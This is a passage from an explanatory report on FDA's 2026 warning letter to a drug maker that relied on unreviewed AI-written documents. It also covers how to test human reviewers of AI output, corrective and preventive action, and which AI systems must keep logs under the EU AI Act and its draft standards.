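On April 2, 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which had used AI to write its documents. The company made homeopathic drugs, including one for shingles and one for genital herpes, and FDA had inspected its plant from October 28 to 30, 2025. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma 5.0* reports that the letter is believed to be the first enforcement action to name the misuse of AI as a deficiency in drug manufacturing.

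Most of the letter concerns problems unrelated to AI. The investigator found insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outside. The company sold its products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. It also didn't properly test its ingredients, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. Some of the ingredients were of a type prone to contamination that has killed people elsewhere. The quality unit, the staff responsible for approving or rejecting materials and documents, didn't make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before releasing the drugs. FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs.

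The company told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules, and that the agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. FDA objected that the company hadn't reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules, but it didn't object to the use of AI in itself. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

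The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without *process validation*, the studies that show a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the required quality. According to the letter, when they pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required". FDA called this overreliance on AI.

Purolea had stopped production by then. If it resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorized member of the quality unit must review and clear every output or recommendation. FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, asked what would happen to the products still on sale, and gave it 15 working days to respond. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not read the letter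 as opposition to AI.

The public letter redacts some details about the agents and quotes no incorrect values from the documents they wrote. It charges the company with failing to review those documents, a charge that would apply even if every specification were correct.

### What would have answered the charge

Better records could have answered some of FDA's findings but not others:

| Finding | What would have answered it |
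|---|---|
| The company didn't review the AI-written documents | Approvals by the quality unit, dated before use, with the drafts, the corrections and the sources the reviewer checked |
| Nobody ensured the review of batch records before release | Signed reviews dated before each release |
| The company hadn't validated its process | A validation study |
| It released drugs without testing for microorganisms | Test results for each batch |
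| It didn't test ingredients adequately | Identity and purity tests for each ingredient |
| The plant had insects and filth in it | A clean plant |

Only the first two findings concern missing review. The rest concern work the company hadn't done, which no log could have replaced. A complete record of the agents' sessions might have confirmed the company's account by showing that their output never mentioned process validation. That would have explained the violation but not excused it, because the manufacturer is responsible for knowing the rules.

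A signature alone would also have been weak evidence of review. For each specification, the quality unit should be able to show which official text the reviewer compared it with, what the reviewer changed and why, and what qualified the reviewer to judge it. An ingredient specification, for example, should match the published pharmacopeia standard, and the record should identify the edition. If the reviewer approved every draft without corrections, an inspector might reasonably question whether the reviewer had read them.

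The biggest gap was that the company had done no process validation. Even a careful reviewer could have missed this, because checking documents one at a time covers only what the agent wrote. To find the gap, the reviewer would have needed to take a list of required activities directly from the regulations, without the agent's help, and look for a document or study behind each one.

### Whether the reviewer would have noticed an error

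An approval record shows that a person clicked to approve a text, but not necessarily that they read it. The draft of Annex 22 requires more than an approval record if a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. Clause 3.3 requires the company to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of the review, and that in some cases a person may have to check every output according to a written procedure.

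Reviewing AI outputs one at a time can miss a pattern of errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool read reports of *deviations*, departures from the approved process, and proposed how serious each one was. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari's team compared the ratings by site, they found that one site never received anything above medium. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Its reports lacked the words the tool relied on, such as "sterile", so the tool rated its events too low, including some that should have been high.

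The approvals in that case were genuine, and a log of them would have been complete, but the error was visible only when a few months of results were viewed side by side. A company should therefore store ratings, drafts and corrections so that they can be compared by site, product and reviewer, and should compare them regularly.

Drapeau proposes testing reviewers by giving them documents with known faults, such as an invented reference, an altered fact or a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support, and measuring how many they find under realistic time pressure. The result would apply only to that reviewer using that version of the system for that task, and a change to any of these would require a new assessment. He compares this with the trial runs in which makers of sterile drugs use a nutrient broth in place of the drug. If the broth is contaminated, the room, equipment and people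 fail the test as a whole.

Testing reviewers with planted faults gives better evidence than a training certificate, but small tests give imprecise results. A reviewer who finds 18 of 20 planted faults has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Reviewers who know they are being tested will also read more carefully than usual, so the company should mix the planted faults into normal work and remove them before anyone can use the documents.

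Review time is easy to measure because software already records it. It can help identify implausible reviews, such as one person approving forty long procedures in an afternoon. A long review time doesn't confirm that the review was good, since a document can stay open while its reader is away.

### Corrective and preventive action

When a company finds a fault, quality rules require it to investigate the cause as well as repair the document. A *correction* fixes the faulty item, as when the pump manufacturer changes 90 seconds to 30. A *corrective action* removes the cause of a fault so that it doesn't recur, and a *preventive action* removes the cause of a fault that hasn't happened yet. Companies refer to corrective and preventive action together as CAPA. ISO 13485 requires them to determine the cause, decide whether action is necessary, carry it out, check that it does no harm elsewhere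 and review whether it worked. In its letter, FDA likewise made Purolea responsible for finding the causes of its violations and preventing their recurrence.

The procedure depends on finding the right cause, because an action aimed at the wrong one changes nothing. Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* makes the point that the place where a failure appears isn't necessarily the place to fix it. The pump's fault appeared in a test laboratory, and a hurried investigation could have ended in several ways:

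| Supposed cause | Action | Would it prevent a repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| The test engineer used the wrong limit | Retrain the test engineer | No, the engineer followed the approved test |
| The reviewer was careless | Retrain the reviewer | Not reliably, because the requirement and the test agree |
| The model invented the number | Switch to a better model | Probably not, because it would receive the same passage |
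| The search returned a superseded document | Remove old revisions and reject any passage marked "superseded" | Yes, for limits from old revisions |
| The script never checked the limit against the specification in force | Add that comparison | Yes, for wrong limits from any source |

The first three actions would look acceptable in a CAPA file. Retraining is especially popular because it is quick and doesn't require changing a system. But it treats the problem as human error, and the EU's GMP guide requires a company that blames human error to justify this and to make sure that it hasn't overlooked a fault in the process or the system.

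Automated attribution can shorten the search for a cause, but at its current accuracy it can only suggest where to look. To locate the cause, the manufacturer needs the trace and the replay, which both require records from the original run. Without those records, the manufacturer would know that the limit was wrong but could only guess whether the search, the prompt or the model caused the error.

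If the company can't establish the cause, for instance because the provider has withdrawn the model, the EU's guide allows it to identify the most likely cause and address that. This is sensible, but a manufacturer that regularly closes investigations by naming the model as the probable cause has a defect in its logging that deserves a separate CAPA.

Once the company has located the cause, it can also work out where else to look for the problem. For the pump, every other draft that received a passage from revision 3 needs a correction if its limit is wrong. As a preventive action, the manufacturer could look for superseded documents in the indexes of its other products. Bhandari's client took a similar step after the review by requiring a formal change request and an assessment before anyone could use the tool at a site it hadn't learned from, which protects sites where nothing had gone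 wrong yet.

To check that the action worked, the manufacturer should put a copy of revision 3 back into a test index, repeat the original request and similar ones, and confirm that the new rule rejects the old passage every time. The new rule and the cleaned index are also changes to software in the quality system, so under clause 4.1.6 the manufacturer has to consider whether to revalidate the pipeline before it drafts the next requirement.

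## What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU's AI Act will require a log of what an AI system did, but only for systems that count as *high-risk*, and not before December 2027. The Act probably won't apply to most pipelines that draft documents, code and tests, because its product rules cover AI inside a regulated product. The rules now in force for vehicles, devices and medicines don't explicitly require such a log.

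### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

The Act divides most duties between two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. For a diagnostic device, the provider is usually the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital.

Article 12 governs the system's design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log has to include events that are relevant for:

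- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a *substantial modification*, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose
- monitoring the system after it goes on sale, which is the provider's job
- monitoring the system in daily operation, which is the deployer's job

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The database field has much the same purpose as the index snapshot in the pump's retrieval record. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events to log. The appliedAI Institute advises deriving them from the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

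Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The pump's fault was discovered after five months, so a company that deleted its logs after six would have had about four weeks to find and save the right trace. None of the three articles mentions tamper-evident storage.

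The Act's technical documentation is separate from the logs. The provider writes it to show that the system's design complies, before the system goes on sale, and must keep it for 10 years afterwards. It describes how the provider built and tested the system, including any pre-trained models or tools from other companies. For a diagnostic device, the documentation would include how many tumors the device found in testing, while the log would show which version read a particular patient's scan.

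### A model that drafts a pump requirement

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that the system is a product covered by the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or a *safety component* of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second is that the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement.

An infusion pump needs an outside assessment, so the Act's logging rules would apply to the drafting pipeline if it were a safety component of the pump. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of the regulated product. No part of the pipeline goes into the pump. The requirement it drafted shapes the pump, but that requirement is a text, not an AI system. The Act therefore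 doesn't require the manufacturer to log the run.

The same model could be high-risk in another role. The draft guidelines also cover AI that a company supplies as a remote service. If a hospital pump used a hosted model to determine when to sound its alarm, that service would probably be a safety component, even if the same model had drafted the requirement.

One argument for including the drafting pipeline is that a component can qualify because its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. The guidelines give the example of AI that saves fuel in a household gas appliance, which is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, and a wrong alarm limit can also kill. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added paragraph 1b to Article 6, under which AI systems whose failure would endanger health and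 safety "shall qualify as safety components". The paragraph doesn't say that they must be part of a product, so on its own it would seem to include the pump pipeline.

However, paragraph 1b limits paragraph 1a's exclusion for AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or convenience. Under the Act's definition, a safety component still has to be part of a product or an AI system, and the pipeline is no more part of the pump than the manufacturer's word processor is. This seems much the better reading, but no court has confirmed it. The European Commission (2026) notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

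Agents that do more than write drafts are harder to classify. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend to linked agentic systems whose actions serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that wrote an alarm limit and then loaded it into pumps already in hospitals might be such a system.

The Act still imposes some duties outside the high-risk category. The manufacturer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but doesn't have to guarantee a particular level. Providers of systems that generate text must mark their output in a machine-readable way, and those whose systems were on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The mark could help an auditor recognize a machine-written requirement, but it wouldn't identify the run that produced it. The duties of general-purpose model developers don't include keeping logs of a customer's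 runs.

### A diagnostic device that contains a model

Suppose a medical device contains a model that marks possible tumors on chest scans. The EU's medical device regulations are listed in Section A of Annex I, and the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by that section. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports that these requirements add to the device regulations. This diagnostic software needs an outside assessment, so the device is high-risk and will have to log events automatically.

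The Omnibus may reduce this duty. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can follow product law instead of particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, if that law protects people at least as well. These articles include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. A manufacturer could therefore be excused from some logging while the hospital still had to keep the logs it controlled. A separate revision of the device regulations could also change how the Act applies to devices.

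If the manufacturer builds the device on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the manufacturer needs to comply. For logging, the agreement should at least require the service to report its exact model version with every response. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A manufacturer that downloads an open model may still struggle to get such an agreement.

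### A driving function in a type-approved car

The laws on vehicle type approval are in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in that section. A function that steers a car can count as high-risk, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 aren't among the few articles that the Omnibus lists as applying to it. The carmaker's logging duties come from vehicle law, including the rules on data recorders. A model that only drafts braking tests is outside the Act's logging rules for the same reason as the pump pipeline.

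According to the Omnibus, the laws in Section B will "in due course" include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, including Article 12. The Omnibus sets no date for cars, but it does set one for machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, including those on logging and keeping logs. These must apply by August 2, 2028, so a robot on the carmaker's assembly line may have to keep AI logs before the car does.

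### The postponed dates

The first high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that is high-risk because of a product in Annex I.

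| AI system | Do the Act's logging duties apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Model that drafts a pump requirement | Probably not | No date |
| Diagnostic device that contains a model | Yes, unless the Commission limits them | August 2, 2028 |
| Driving function in a type-approved car | Not directly | No date for equivalent vehicle rules |
| Safety component of a factory robot | Through the machinery regulation | August 2, 2028 at the latest |
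| AI that evaluates employees | Yes | December 2, 2027 |

A manufacturer might not expect the last row to apply to it. If it used AI to score how carefully its engineers review machine-written drafts, that system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI for monitoring and evaluating employees. The company might then have to log the scoring system but not the pipeline that writes the drafts.

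The duties don't apply to systems already on the market on the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A diagnostic device that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 12. Replacing its AI model would probably end the exemption, but the Omnibus doesn't specify how large a change has to be to do so.

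### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Article 12 names few events, so providers will depend on two standards for the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical specification and that prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, connects it to the AI Act. A company will need both because prEN 18229-1 lists ISO/IEC 24970 among its required references.

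ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes log entries that can contain a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. The system's operation, automated monitoring or human oversight can trigger an entry. The provider has to explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events to log. According to the introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

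VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information that the draft requires. Much of it concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations and retries. These entries would have helped little with the pump, because the search that returned revision 3 produced no error. But the draft also names the use of stored or external data as a possible source of log entries, and a provider that acted on this would record retrieved passages.

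CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* organizes logging around the purposes in Article 12. The provider first examines the hazardous situations the system could contribute to, and their characteristics determine which extra requirements apply. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. That could take years for a missed tumor, so six months of logs would be far too little.

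Neither standard sets a fixed granularity. The European draft's "traceability levels" depend on the possible harm, not on whether a log records steps or tokens. Under the international draft, risk determines which events a provider logs, and the provider must record relevant inputs and outputs often enough to manage that risk. For example, a system might log more often during a cyberattack.

Neither standard's table of contents includes a clause on reproducing outputs. The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, which does not require reproducing its outputs. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy and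 robustness, which is weaker than requiring identical output.

Both standards are still awaiting adoption in Europe. The international one reached its final draft in spring 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a German project page, already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but ISO/IEC's undated listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still shows a final draft. DIN also lists the European version of this standard as a final draft, with publication planned for June 2027. The European logging standard went out for comment on May 28, 2026. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), the Serbian listing, gives a 12-week ballot, so voting should have ended in August. CEN plans to publish the standard in May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

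Even then, following the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* reports that the first published standard written to support the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management.

### Whether system logs are enough

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what or to oversight that didn't work. It proposes also recording when authority passed between person and system, whether the system kept to its declared role, when someone checked or corrected its work, and who made the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and Moffatt v. Air Canada,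 in which a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare.

This goes further than the law's text clearly supports. Article 12 explicitly requires a record of the people who verified a result only for biometric systems, which suggests that lawmakers didn't mean to require it everywhere. But it is good advice for the diagnostic device. If the log shows only that the model marked nothing on a scan, an investigator can't tell whether the radiologist examined the scan independently or saw the empty result first and looked no further.
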